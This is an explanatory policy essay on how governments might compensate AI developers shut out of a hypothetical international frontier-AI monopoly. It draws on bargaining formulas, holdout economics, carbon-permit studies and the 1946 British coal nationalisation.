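# Paying AI Companies Shut Out of a Joint International Project: Buyouts, Shares and Contracts

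## Who would be shut out, and what they could be offered

A handful of private companies, most of them American, train the world's most capable AI systems. Some researchers want governments to take over that work through a joint project, an international organisation that several states would found and oversee together. In the stricter proposals, member governments would give the joint project a monopoly on frontier development, which means training AI systems at least as capable as the best that exist, by forbidding it to everyone else. Excluded firms are the developers that would have to stop because of that ban.

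No joint project exists, and governments have so far discussed much milder measures. In September 2026 leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of AI models before release and suggested a new international body to set standards and verify compliance, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Such a body would inspect developers but leave them in business, yet the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. The United States and 16 other countries did endorse an initiative on AI for scientific discovery, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), but that is cooperation on using AI and on access to computing.

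The monopoly is so far a proposal in research papers. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single secure facility as the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a coalition of democracies, led by the United States, whose members would ban frontier training outside the project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Both proposals come with large caveats. The MAGIC paper left political feasibility aside, and Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote it, now wants governments to ban superintelligence outright, as he argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Forethought's author calls the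 note work in progress and does not plan to take it further.

The main reason for a monopoly is that a sole developer can stop to test its systems without losing its place. When several developers compete, any one that stops falls behind, so each has a reason to keep going. Forethought thinks that pauses of even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI speeds up its own development. A sole developer could also prioritize less dangerous uses and more easily protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from theft. Hausenloy and colleagues add that inspecting a finished system may be too late, since dangerous abilities can appear during training. They conclude that supervision has to cover training itself, which should happen in one place and be banned everywhere else.

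Advocates of a monopoly admit that it would concentrate power that someone may abuse, bring slow bureaucracy and reduce innovation. Other plans for international development avoid a monopoly altogether. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want mid-sized powers to pool their computers and researchers to compete with American and Chinese developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership that would include the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies from the start. A new competitor may annoy the existing companies, but unlike the ban, it does not put them out of frontier work.

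How many firms a ban would exclude depends on the threshold governments choose. Both monopoly proposals base it on the computation used to train a model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in their 2023 proposal, MAGIC, which would keep narrow systems legal, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud. Forethought suggests 10²⁷, a thousand times more, and would let a company exceed it with the project's approval and under its oversight. Forethought's project would also hire one or more existing companies to do the development, so some of today's rivals might be included while others were shut out.

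### What each group would lose, and how it could fight

An excluded developer would keep its existing models, customers and computers but lose its next model, which is most of the value in this business. jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier lab for a few years, describes the cycle in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* Customers move to the best model, their use provides training data for the next one, and the revenue helps the company raise money for more computing power. Better models also help the company's programmers build the next ones. A company barred from training a successor drops out of this cycle, and its current products lose value as soon as the joint project releases something better.

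At the end of November 2026, the heads of several AI developers publicly asked for limits on their own industry. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that government should have the authority to block training runs or releases, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip humans. This is evidence that they take the danger seriously, but only weak evidence that they would accept exclusion, because limits of this kind bind every competitor and leave all of them in business. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups can't. If Sacks is right, large developers welcome regulation out of self-interest, and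 the same self-interest would lead them to fight a monopoly held by someone else.

A company that is shut out could lobby or sue. When an American law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, TikTok went to court within weeks, arguing in part that the government was taking its property without compensation, as *TakeTok* recounts. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued California over a law that only required it to publish general information about its training data, before the law had even taken effect. A federal court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, expects more such cases. Even a lawsuit that fails can do damage, because the ban may not be in force while the case is in court.

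A company's threat to move abroad is weaker than it looks if enough countries join the project. Forethought's list of founding members includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea because they help make advanced chips. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose access to AI-related trade, so a company that moved to one of them might be unable to buy chips. The threat would be stronger if members let chips through to those countries.

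Shareholders would lose any part of the share price that depends on future models. They can also sue, but they often cannot decide whether the company accepts an offer. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes how AI companies separate ownership from control. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but casts 61% of the votes. A nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI appoints the company's whole board. Under the structure Anthropic plans for its stock market listing, a trust and a founders' company will together be able to elect every director through special shares that carry no claim on the company's economic value. Compensation would therefore go mainly to people who cannot accept a deal on the company's behalf, and those who can accept it may care about something other than money.

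Staff also hold shares, so they would lose money in the same way, as well as the work they came to do. They may have more power to obstruct than anyone else on the list. Much of a frontier developer's knowledge exists only in its researchers' heads, and no court can order them to be inventive. In jhallard's imagined scenario, the US government forces a lab to alter a model. Staff don't strike, but they stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. The job takes twice as long as usual, and then three or four key researchers leave. Many of the most valuable researchers are already so rich that another million dollars means little to them.

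That scenario is invented, though, and it concerns pressure on a single company while its rivals carry on. Under a monopoly, a researcher who quits has no other frontier developer to join. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the facility's exclusive access to attract top talent, and some researchers might well follow the work. But a monopoly doesn't stop researchers from retiring, or from turning up every day and contributing little.

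Suppliers of cloud computing and chips are less certain to lose out. They would lose several competing customers, and some would also lose as investors. Abecassis and colleagues mention Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic. But Forethought wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so total sales might rise, although the suppliers would then depend on one very large buyer that could press hard for lower prices. Cloud companies would also have unusual leverage under MAGIC, because governments would order them to block any training run above the limit. Governments would therefore rely on these companies to enforce the ban, even though some of them have a stake in the excluded firms.

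Lenders have claims on a company's future revenue, which exclusion would shrink. According to jhallard, AI developers have also signed contracts for computing power, each worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, on the assumption that they could keep raising money. If a developer can no longer pay, the data-centre owner it signed with may struggle to repay its own loans. A lender can refuse to refinance and can sue over a default, but its best argument is probably the fear of a wider crash. In jhallard's scenario, that fear is enough to make the government guarantee the lab's loans and computing contracts.

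All of this could continue after a treaty takes effect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects organisations with an economic stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limits, regardless of its purpose. If the agreement has a fixed end date, they can organise around it.

### What the law would owe, and what consent would cost

Governments might pay an excluded firm because a court would make them, or because they want it to stop opposing the project. The two sums can differ widely.

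In the United States, the legal claim to compensation rests on the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that AI companies built their models on the work of millions of people without permission or payment, and that the public should reclaim the wealth. A reply published by Reason (2026) holds that taking the companies' property without compensation would be unconstitutional. That seems right for an outright seizure, though the government might owe less than shareholders hope. Porcaro points out that a government could seize only the shares that control a company. At Anthropic these shares have no economic value of their own, so a court might set compensation far below the whole company's value. Porcaro also calls this approach novel and expects judges to be sceptical.

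A ban on frontier development seizes nothing, which weakens an excluded firm's legal claim to compensation. Musser sets out how American courts decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking. A regulation that destroys all economically beneficial use of the property is a taking. Otherwise, judges weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and how closely the measure resembles a classic seizure. An excluded firm that still sells its old models has not lost all use of its property, so it would probably have to argue under the second, vaguer test. It would have a better case if the joint project demanded its model weights or training methods, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. But courts have excused governments from paying for emergency actions, and have given states more leeway to protect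 public health. A stronger safety case for the joint project would therefore make it easier to argue that its founders owe nothing.

Legal compensation depends on what property someone has lost, but the price of their consent depends on how much they can obstruct the project. A researcher who could wreck a training programme by resigning owns no part of it, so the law would owe that researcher nothing if it closed. A small shareholder may have a valid claim but no way to delay anything. A government could therefore pay everything a court would award and still face a hostile industry, or it could owe nothing and find it wise to pay anyway. Paying excluded firms to stop resisting means buying their consent, so the law matters mainly as a fallback, since a firm that expects a large award in court will not settle for less.

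### Three things to offer

In a buyout, a government or the joint project buys a whole company, or only its frontier business, by agreement or by compulsion. Shares give the firm a stake in the joint project, so it earns money if the project succeeds. Forethought would let companies buy non-voting shares, and describes this as a way to make the plan "more palatable" to the private sector. Contracts give the firm paid work from the project, and licences let it sell products built on the project's models.

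| Offer | Who gives what | Who bears the risk | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyout | Governments or the project give cash or bonds; the owners give up the company or its frontier business | The buyer, if the business proves worth less than the price; the former owners, if their bonds lose value | Nothing, or its business outside frontier development |
| Shares | The project gives a stake in its profits; the firm gives up frontier development and may also pay for the shares | The firm and the governments together | Its company and a share of future gains, perhaps without a vote |
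| Contracts and licences | The project gives paid work or access to its models; the firm gives up independent frontier development | Mostly the firm, if the project cancels or changes the terms | Its company, staff and customers |

Governments would probably have to combine buyouts, shares and contracts, because the people and firms that lose out want different things. A lender wants its money back, while a researcher who already has plenty of money may only want to go on doing the research, which a contract offers and a buyout may not.

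### Why coal, railways and satellites

Nobody has paid an AI developer to leave the frontier, so the evidence has to come from other industries, which are only loosely comparable. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay, describes frontier AI, with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, as unlike any industry a state has nationalised. It calls a government takeover unlikely.

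Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947. The comparison is useful because the government had to compensate a whole industry at once, with hundreds of companies whose owners had long opposed nationalisation. However, coal companies had decades of accounts, which made them easier to value than AI companies, which could be worth ten times as much in two years.

The railways followed in 1948. The main companies' shares were traded on the stock exchange, so the government had a market price to start from, as a buyer of Alphabet or Meta would today. This too was a mature industry, and nationalisation applied only in Britain, so a former owner of a British railway or mine could invest the money in a foreign one. An excluded AI firm could not do the equivalent if the ban were worldwide.

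COMSAT is closer to AI in one respect, because its technology was new. The US Congress created it in 1962 as a private company with the American monopoly on international satellite communication, and reserved half of its shares for the telephone and telegraph companies that might otherwise have fought it. COMSAT later represented the United States in Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. But the telephone companies kept their main business and gave up only one that had barely begun, and the US law did not stop other countries from launching their own satellites.

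## How large a payment must be to end a firm's resistance

An excluded firm that receives an offer can take the money or fight the ban. Let V be what the firm is worth if it may continue frontier development, and W what it is worth if it may not. A firm that accepts a payment C ends up with W + C. A firm that fights has a chance p of winning, in which case it keeps V. If it loses, it has W plus K, the compensation that a court or a statute would give it anyway. Fighting also costs L, mostly for lawyers, lobbyists and managers' time. On average, then, fighting leaves the firm with pV + (1 − p)(W + K) − L, and it does at least as well by accepting if

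C ≥ p(V − W) + (1 − p)K − L

The right-hand side is the indifference payment, the smallest sum that leaves the firm no better off fighting than accepting.

An imaginary firm is worth $500 billion with frontier development and $200 billion without it. It has a 40% chance of defeating the ban and would spend $5 billion trying. Full compensation for exclusion would be $300 billion. But if the firm would get nothing after a defeat, it should settle for $115 billion, which is 40% of $300 billion minus the $5 billion cost of fighting. If it would get $100 billion after a defeat, the price rises to $175 billion, because a firm that fights now has a 60% chance of losing and collecting that money.

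A generous compensation law therefore makes a firm's consent more expensive. Helping every excluded firm, whether or not it fought, is also an inefficient way to end resistance. Suppose the joint project gave this firm licences worth $50 billion with no conditions. W would rise to $250 billion and, with K at zero, the indifference payment would fall from $115 billion to $95 billion. The project would have spent $50 billion to reduce the payment by $20 billion. If it offered the same licences only to firms that accept, the full $50 billion would count towards the payment.

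L can be negative. If the ban does not apply while the case is in court, and the delay earns the firm an extra $20 billion, then fighting brings in a net $15 billion, and the price of consent rises from $115 billion to $135 billion. Where control of an AI company is separate from ownership, V is what the people with the votes think frontier work is worth, in money or otherwise.

### When the firm expects far more than the government does

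Now suppose the firm believes it would be worth $2,000 billion if it could carry on, with K at zero and everything else unchanged. It will want $715 billion. A government that values the firm at $500 billion would put its entire loss at less than half that amount. In this example, the payment needed to win the firm's consent exceeds what the government considers full compensation once the firm puts its own future value above about $960 billion.

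Governments could still decide to pay. The most they would be willing to pay depends on what they would lose if the firm won. Suppose they value the monopoly at $1,000 billion, agree that the firm has a 40% chance of destroying it, and would spend $5 billion on the fight themselves. Avoiding the fight is then worth $405 billion to them. That is well above $115 billion, but they would pay $715 billion only if they valued the monopoly at $1,775 billion or more.

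Optimism about AI doesn't have to prevent a deal, because a government that shares it will probably value the monopoly more highly too. A deal is harder when the two sides disagree about AI, which seems likely, since people who run AI developers tend to be there because they expect more from the technology than most finance ministries do. The two sides can also disagree about who would win a fight. A firm that gives itself a 70% chance of winning wants $205 billion, even if everyone accepts that it is worth $500 billion. A government that thinks the firm has a 10% chance gains only $105 billion by avoiding the fight, so they will end up in court even if both are sincere.

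### Buying several firms

A ban would apply to several developers at once, so one firm's resistance helps the others. If a court strikes the ban down, every firm that has not yet sold can go on working, even if it paid nothing towards the case. Each sale therefore leaves the remaining firms with fewer allies and a smaller chance of winning.

Suppose three firms like the one above have a 40% chance of winning if all three resist, 25% if two do and 10% if only one does. The table also shows what happens if a surviving firm becomes more valuable as its rivals disappear.

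| Firms still resisting | Chance of winning | Price of the next firm if V stays at 500 | V if it grows as rivals leave | Price of the next firm then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 40% | 115 | 500 | 115 |
| Two | 25% | 70 | 700 | 120 |
| One | 10% | 25 | 1,500 | 125 |

With V fixed, a government that buys the three firms one at a time pays $210 billion in total. If the firms acted together and each held out for $115 billion, the government would pay $345 billion. It might also get all three for $25 billion each, because a firm that expects the other two to sell can't expect more by refusing. But if each firm expects the others to refuse, none will sell at that price.

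Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, worked out this logic for a monopolist that pays customers not to buy from a rival. The rival needs a minimum number of customers to survive, much as a campaign against a ban needs a minimum of support. In their example, the monopolist must sign up 90 of 100 customers to keep the rival out. If it succeeds, it earns 10 from each of the 100 customers, and each customer loses 14 by paying monopoly prices. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 the monopolist would earn, so exclusion appears unprofitable.

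But suppose the monopolist signs 70 customers at 14 each, for 980. Once that money is spent, the monopolist needs only 20 more signatures. These would cost 280 at the full price and secure another 300 in profit, so everyone can see that the monopolist would pay for them if necessary. The remaining 30 customers know that the rival will fail whatever any one of them does, so they sign for nothing, and the monopolist spends only the original 980 to earn 1,000.

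The margin is thin. In a reply to critics, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stressed that such contracts are normally too expensive and are worthwhile only under limited conditions. In their original article, they call a customer "crucial" if its refusal alone would let the rival in, and a crucial customer won't sign for less than the full 14. Many of 100 customers are dispensable, but perhaps none of four or five frontier AI developers is, so each might hold out for the full amount.

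If the joint project couldn't work without one firm's engineers or models, that firm would be certain to win by refusing. With p equal to 1, its indifference payment, the least it would accept, is 295, which is nearly full compensation. It can hold out for more, because the project may be worth far more than that to the governments. If two firms are essential, each could try to claim the same surplus, and there may be no price that satisfies both.

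The right-hand side of the table shows a different reason to hold out. If a firm that survived the ban would have the private market to itself, its prize grows as its rivals leave. In the example, this growth more than offsets the fall in its chance of winning. The last firm to sell gets the most, so every firm has a reason to wait.

Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) covers both situations with one general model, in which someone makes offers to many parties and each party's payoff depends on what the others accept. Whoever makes the offers gains by reducing what each party could get by refusing. The buyer tends to buy more than would be best for all the parties together when acceptance by some hurts those who refuse, and too little when it helps them. A company takeover by a capable new owner helps those who refuse, because shareholders who sell raise the value of the shares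 that others keep, so each would prefer that the others sell. Mergers similarly help competitors that stay outside them. An AI buyout could help or hurt the firms that refuse, depending on whether a firm that held out alone would have a realistic chance of carrying on. Under a well-enforced ban it would have little chance, so firms would hurry to sell.

In Segal's model, the buyer does best by offering everyone good terms and threatening anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available. A government would do this by paying firms that sign and making K zero for firms that don't. But courts also influence K, so the government may be unable to carry out the threat.

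Governments may also find it hard to offer different firms different prices. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested the strategy in a laboratory, with participants playing the seller and the buyers. When the seller had to make everyone the same offer, letting the buyers talk to one another made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. When the buyers could talk, allowing the seller to make them different offers made exclusion more likely. AI developers are few and can easily talk to each other, so a law that promised them all equal terms would probably raise the price. Unequal terms, however, would be hard to defend in a parliament.

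### When nobody knows who will lose

All of this assumes that firms know they will be excluded, but they may not know this under a plan like Forethought's, in which the project hires one or more existing developers. Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) explains how such uncertainty can defeat a reform that most people would gain from.

In their example, scaled up to 100 voters, a reform will give 60 people $20 each and cost the other 40 people $20 each, for a net gain of $400. Forty of the winners already know who they are. The remaining 60 voters know only that 20 of them will win and 40 will lose, so each expects to lose $6.67 on average and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If everyone had known their own fate, it would have passed by the same margin. The voters are rational and don't mind risk, and they all know that a majority would be happy afterwards.

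Uncertainty can also lead people to pass a reform that most of them come to dislike, but they can repeal it once they see how it has affected them. If they reject a reform, they don't find out how they would have fared under it, so a mistaken rejection persists. Fernandez and Rodrik think this helps explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed freer trade when authoritarian governments imposed it, then became its firmest defenders.

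Developers don't vote on treaties, but the same arithmetic can apply to their lobbying. Suppose the project will hire three of five developers, which gain $50 billion each, and shut out the other two, which lose $100 billion each. If no firm knows which group it will be in, each expects to lose $10 billion, and all five oppose a plan that would benefit three of them. Promising to pay each eventual loser $25 billion brings the expected loss to zero, at a total cost of $50 billion. The promise has to be made before the project names its contractors, and it has to bind both sides, because the two losers will still be $75 billion worse off each and will want to reopen the deal.

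Naming the contractors early would win over three firms at once but create two determined opponents. That may well be the better choice if the two are weak, but it would be a bad one if either could block the project alone.

A 2004 comment on the original article, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, gives a reason to expect support for a reform to grow after it begins. People move into the activities that the reform rewards, then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known beforehand who would gain and who would lose. Developers that rebuilt their businesses around the project's models might come to defend the project for the same reason.

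### Firms that enter in order to be paid

Firms that expect a payment change what they do beforehand. In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) studied this problem for land that a government might take for public use. They found that if the decision to take the land doesn't depend on how the owner uses it, paying nothing leads to efficient investment. Full compensation does not, because an owner who is sure of getting the full value back has no reason to consider that the government may soon demolish the building. If the owner's investment can influence the decision, neither rule is generally efficient.

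Suppose entering frontier AI development costs $10 billion, and the new business will be worth $14 billion if governments leave it alone and nothing if they ban it. There is a 40% chance of a ban. Without compensation, the business is worth $8.4 billion on average, so a sensible investor stays out. With full compensation, the investor gets $14 billion either way and goes in. If the ban comes, the public pays $14 billion for a company that should not have been started.

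Even if companies are paid only for their consent, they still have an incentive to qualify for payment. Once the joint project looks certain, a small company might spend $1 billion on a single training run above the legal threshold, just to count as a frontier developer. Suppose it can plausibly claim that exclusion will cost it $20 billion, has a 10% chance of winning in court and would spend $500 million on the case. Its indifference payment is then $1.5 billion (10% of $20 billion, minus the legal costs), which is $500 million more than it spent on the training run.

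With land, the waste is mostly money, but the prospect of compensating AI companies would also draw more researchers and computers into the race that the project is meant to end, in the last years before it starts. Governments could pay only firms that were already at the frontier on some date before the announcement, but investors who had followed the debate might have invested before that date.

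Refusing to pay anything can also cause harm. Blume and colleagues make an exception for governments that suffer from "fiscal illusion", meaning they ignore costs that don't appear in their budgets. A project that could exclude firms without paying them might set its threshold far too low and shut down harmless work. Some economists also doubt that compensation has to distort investment. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, finds that landowners invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule. But in Miceli's model the landowners also authorise how much land the government acquires. AI investors would not decide how many firms the project excludes, and other taxpayers would pay nearly all of the compensation, so this result gives little assurance that AI investment would stay efficient.

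### What carbon permits suggest about the price

Economists have calculated how much it would take to compensate powerful industries for a limit on carbon emissions. A government can set such a limit by issuing a fixed number of permits and requiring one for every ton emitted. If it sells the permits, fossil fuel companies lose money. If it gives the companies some for free, the value of those permits offsets the loss. In *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies*, Bovenberg and Goulder (2001) calculated how many free permits would leave shareholders no worse off.

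They used a computer model of the American economy with 13 industries, in which firms look ahead when they invest and find it costly to install or remove equipment. They ran the model with and without a carbon price that rises to $25 a ton over three years, and compared each industry's share value in the two simulations. Then they looked for the proportion of permits that would have to be free for the two values to be equal.

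Giving coal companies 4.3% of their permits for free was enough to cover their losses, and for oil and gas companies the figure was 15%. The coal industry's shares lost $4.9 billion, more than a quarter of their value, but the permits it needed were worth about $119 billion, so a small fraction of them covered the loss. Coal companies lost so little because they could pass more than 90% of the carbon price on to their customers, even in the early years. When Bovenberg and Goulder varied the carbon price, the sensitivity of demand and the cost of moving equipment, the figure for coal stayed between 3.2% and 6.7%. Hafstead, Goulder and Dworsky (2010) later reached a similar conclusion in *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods Under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*, finding that giving away fewer than 15% of the permits is generally enough to prevent profit losses.

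These simulations estimate profits, not whether coal companies would accept the compensation. A company whose losses would be covered by 4.3% of the permits may still fight for all of them. In Bovenberg and Goulder's model, giving the industry every permit free makes coal shares about eleven times as valuable, a gain of about $177 billion. Even a one-in-ten chance of that gain is worth about $18 billion, several times the compensation needed to cover shareholders' losses. In the formula, V is the best deal a company could win by fighting, which can be much better for it than being left alone.

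The model also treats all the firms in an industry as alike, so some companies may lose heavily even if the industry breaks even on average. It assumes that workers move between industries at no cost, so it leaves out the losses of miners who lose their jobs. Oil refiners and electric utilities, which received no free permits, still lost around 5% of their share value. All of these companies and workers can lobby against the policy, and the miners can also vote against it.

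An excluded AI developer would probably be more expensive to satisfy than a coal company. Under a permit scheme, coal companies go on selling coal, at a higher price that their customers pay. An excluded developer can't sell new frontier models, and the profit from scarcity goes to the joint project. The project could hand back some of that profit, but it would have to give up a much larger part than in the coal case. A small part can be enough when the profit is many times larger than the losses, as in the coal model, where the whole industry's shares were worth $17.6 billion, a fraction of what the permits were worth. An AI developer's value already consists largely of the future profits that the project would take over.

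## British coal: a total fixed by a tribunal and paid in government bonds

In 1946 the British government had to price the country's coal industry, which was made up of about 850 separate undertakings. It was setting up a National Coal Board with the sole right to mine coal in Great Britain, much as a joint project would have the sole right to frontier AI development. The owners would lose their mines and could not open new ones.

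### Why a tribunal set the total

Ministers had trouble with the price early on. A memorandum from the Ministry of Fuel and Power mentioned "difficulties about compensation" and proposed sending the question to arbitrators and delaying the nationalisation bill until they had reported. The government accepted arbitration but did not wait for the result. Emanuel Shinwell, the minister in charge, opened the main Commons debate on the bill in January 1946, according to Hansard (1946), the official record of Parliament. The tribunal did not settle the total until July.

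The *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946* therefore contains no price. It leaves the tribunal to set the total for the main colliery assets, known as the global sum, on terms that Shinwell had already agreed with the Mining Association of Great Britain, the owners' organisation. Parliament was promising to pay an unknown amount, and the owners had agreed to a procedure that might award them less than they wanted. This suited the government politically, because opponents could attack the method but had no figure to call too low.

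The tribunal sat for six weeks and awarded £164,660,000, according to *State Ownership* (1946), a report in New Zealand's Greymouth Evening Star. It met in private, with both sides' consent. In a question printed in Hansard (1946), the MP Edward Keeling said the chairman had praised both sides' conduct of the case as a model. Keeling wanted the proceedings published to help other industries facing nationalisation, but Shinwell refused.

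The award covered what the Act calls "coal industry value". Before nationalisation, owners and miners in each district worked out wages from accounts of the local industry's results. An asset had coal industry value if those accounts treated its use as part of coal mining. Broadly, that meant pits and their machinery but not coke ovens or brickworks. The Act used the accounting practice of June 1939, so owners could not gain by reclassifying assets once nationalisation was in prospect.

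### Profits times a multiple

A buyer can value an established business by multiplying its net maintainable revenue, the yearly profit it could be expected to go on earning, by a number of "years' purchase". A buyer who wants a return of 10% a year will pay ten years' purchase, while one who thinks the profits are riskier and wants 12.5% will pay eight.

Keeling asked how much the tribunal thought the coal industry would have earned each year in private hands, and what multiple of those earnings, or "years' purchase", it had used to set the award. Shinwell replied that the tribunal had supplied neither figure and had no duty to state anything except the total (Hansard, 1946). The award could represent annual earnings of £16.5 million at ten years' purchase, or £20.6 million at eight. An owner who thought it too low couldn't tell whether the tribunal had expected poor profits or had doubted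 that good ones would last. Without those figures, the award was hard to challenge and nearly useless as a guide to what multiple another buyer should pay.

Later figures give a rough idea of how generous the whole settlement was. In October 1949 Hugh Gaitskell, Shinwell's successor, told the Commons that one-third of the companies' former profits came to about £8 million a year, which would be close to the interest due on their compensation (Hansard, 1949). The owners therefore exchanged an uncertain income for a guaranteed one about a third as large. Their former profits were about £24 million a year, and the £292 million they eventually received for their assets was about twelve times as much. This multiple is not the tribunal's, because the profits came from the war years and their aftermath, when the government controlled the industry, and included businesses such as coke ovens.

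The main difficulty with a frontier AI developer would be setting the revenue figure. A company that spends everything it earns on its next model may have no profit to multiply, so a tribunal would have to predict one, and that prediction would determine nearly the whole award.

### Dividing a fixed sum

A Central Valuation Board had to divide the £164.66 million among 21 districts. It recommended a division on 1 February 1949, two and a half years after the award, according to The National Archives' *Ministry of Fuel and Power and Successor*. It took that long partly because the owners' district associations argued at length for larger shares.

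District boards then valued each undertaking at the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on the day of the takeover if Parliament had not passed the Act. They added nothing for the fact that the sale was compulsory. Because these valuations would not add up to the district's share of the global sum, the Act scaled them all by the same proportion:

payment = undertaking's valuation × district's share ÷ all valuations in the district

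Suppose a district receives £8 million and its collieries have a combined valuation of £10 million. A colliery valued at £1 million gets £800,000. If its owners persuade the board to raise the valuation to £1.5 million, the combined valuation becomes £10.5 million and they get about £1.14 million. The extra amount, about £340,000, comes out of the shares of the district's other collieries, and the government pays nothing more.

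Once the tribunal had fixed the total, the owners were competing with each other for shares of it. William Blyton, a Labour MP who spoke for the miners, said in the 1949 debate that the owners had stopped fighting the miners and were fighting among themselves. Peter Roberts, a Conservative MP and managing director of a colliery company, instead blamed the ministry for the delay. The ministry had to list what each company had handed over before a board could value anything, and Roberts reckoned that about 90% of companies were still waiting for this. Alfred Robens, a junior minister, conceded that the companies were not responsible for the whole delay. The average inventory ran to 100 sheets and the longest to some 250,000, and the people who could check them were busy running the mines.

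A global sum might similarly stop AI developers from inflating their claims at public expense. But they would have to accept the total before anyone divided it, and a company that could block the joint project alone would have little reason to let a formula set its share.

There was no global sum for coke ovens, brickworks and other subsidiary assets, because the figures needed to estimate one did not exist. The district boards valued them separately and the government paid the full amount, so a higher valuation cost the public more. Classifying an asset as subsidiary therefore added to the government's bill, while classifying it as a colliery asset only reduced the other owners' shares. The minister classified each asset, but an owner who objected could have the decision reviewed by two accountants, one from a firm that had worked for the owners on the old wage calculations and one from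 a firm that had worked for the miners.

Owners could also challenge the valuations. Each board issued a draft valuation, heard the parties if they asked, and then gave its decision (Hansard, 1950). Either side could take that decision to an independent referee, whose valuation was final. By February 1954 the boards had finished valuing subsidiary assets in only six districts (Hansard, 1954).

### Investment before the takeover

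An owner who expects to lose a mine has little reason to buy new equipment for it. The Act therefore refunded, in cash, any capital spending since 1 August 1945 that the minister had authorised. Labour had won the general election days earlier. The boards subtracted the refund from the value of the asset so that the owner was not paid twice. The Coal Board could also refuse to take over contracts signed after 1 August if they were unnecessary or careless, although the other party could go to arbitration.

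These rules were meant to keep useful investment going without rewarding the wasteful kind that Blume and colleagues later analysed. The refunds eventually totalled £18 million, so some owners kept investing. The rules depended on a minister who could judge whether a mine needed a new machine. Judging whether an AI developer needs another large training run would be harder, especially since a ban is meant to stop such runs.

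### The wait for payment

The Coal Board took over the mines on 1 January 1947. The next table, from Hansard (1953), shows the compensation paid in each financial year.

| Year ending 31 March | Paid (£) | Total so far (£ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1947 | 270,420 | 0.3 |
| 1948 | 159,048 | 0.4 |
| 1949 | 23,704,830 | 24.1 |
| 1950 | 10,700,868 | 34.8 |
| 1951 | 52,197,098 | 87.0 |
| 1952 | 53,467,588 | 140.5 |
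| 1953 | 51,241,369 | 191.7 |
| 1954 (to 30 November 1953) | 11,992,037 | 203.7 |

In 1946 a Treasury minister hoped to settle compensation well within two years, but more than three years after losing their mines, the former owners had received about a ninth of what they would eventually get. By April 1955 the government had issued about 95% of the estimated total, and most of the unfinished valuations were in litigation (Hansard 1955). The process cost about £6.5 million, including £4.5 million for the former owners' own expenses (Hansard 1957). The total cost was only about 2% of what the owners received, so the main drawback was the time the process took.

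While the companies waited, the government paid them half their former yearly profit in each of the first two years. A company could base this profit on its most recent year before July 1946 or on the average of two earlier years, with a minimum of four old pence per ton of coal. If these payments exceeded the interest due on its compensation, the company kept the difference. Gaitskell said the payments were well above the interest.

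The two-year limit was partly meant to hurry everyone along. When it expired with most of the work unfinished, Parliament extended the payments at one-third of former profits and made companies repay any excess over the interest. Roberts complained that this removed the pressure to finish. Directors kept their posts while the valuation lasted, lawyers and engineers kept earning fees, and shareholders who might have protested were now receiving money. Roberts, who was one of those directors, wanted deadlines for the ministry and the valuation boards as well as for the companies.

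### Bonds that companies could not sell

The government paid most of the compensation in Treasury stock (government bonds). The Act required the stock's market value on the day of issue to equal the compensation owed. If stock with a face value of £100 was selling for £90, an owner who was owed £900 would get stock with a face value of £1,000. This protected owners if bond prices fell before they received their stock, but they bore the loss from any later fall. The first issue, in June 1950, paid 3½% a year and was due for repayment between 1977 and 1980, according to Hansard (1950).

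Under the original Act, a company that stayed in business could sell its government stock only to pay certain debts, or if it convinced the Treasury that it needed money for its business. If it closed down, it could pass the stock to its shareholders, who could sell whenever they liked. Anthony Eden, leading for the Conservatives in the January 1946 debate, compared the restriction to giving a man a cheque for his property and then stopping it at the bank. He also quoted *The Economist*, which thought the restriction served the chancellor's drive for cheap borrowing. Parliament removed the restriction in 1949 (Hansard 1980), before the Treasury had issued any of the stock.

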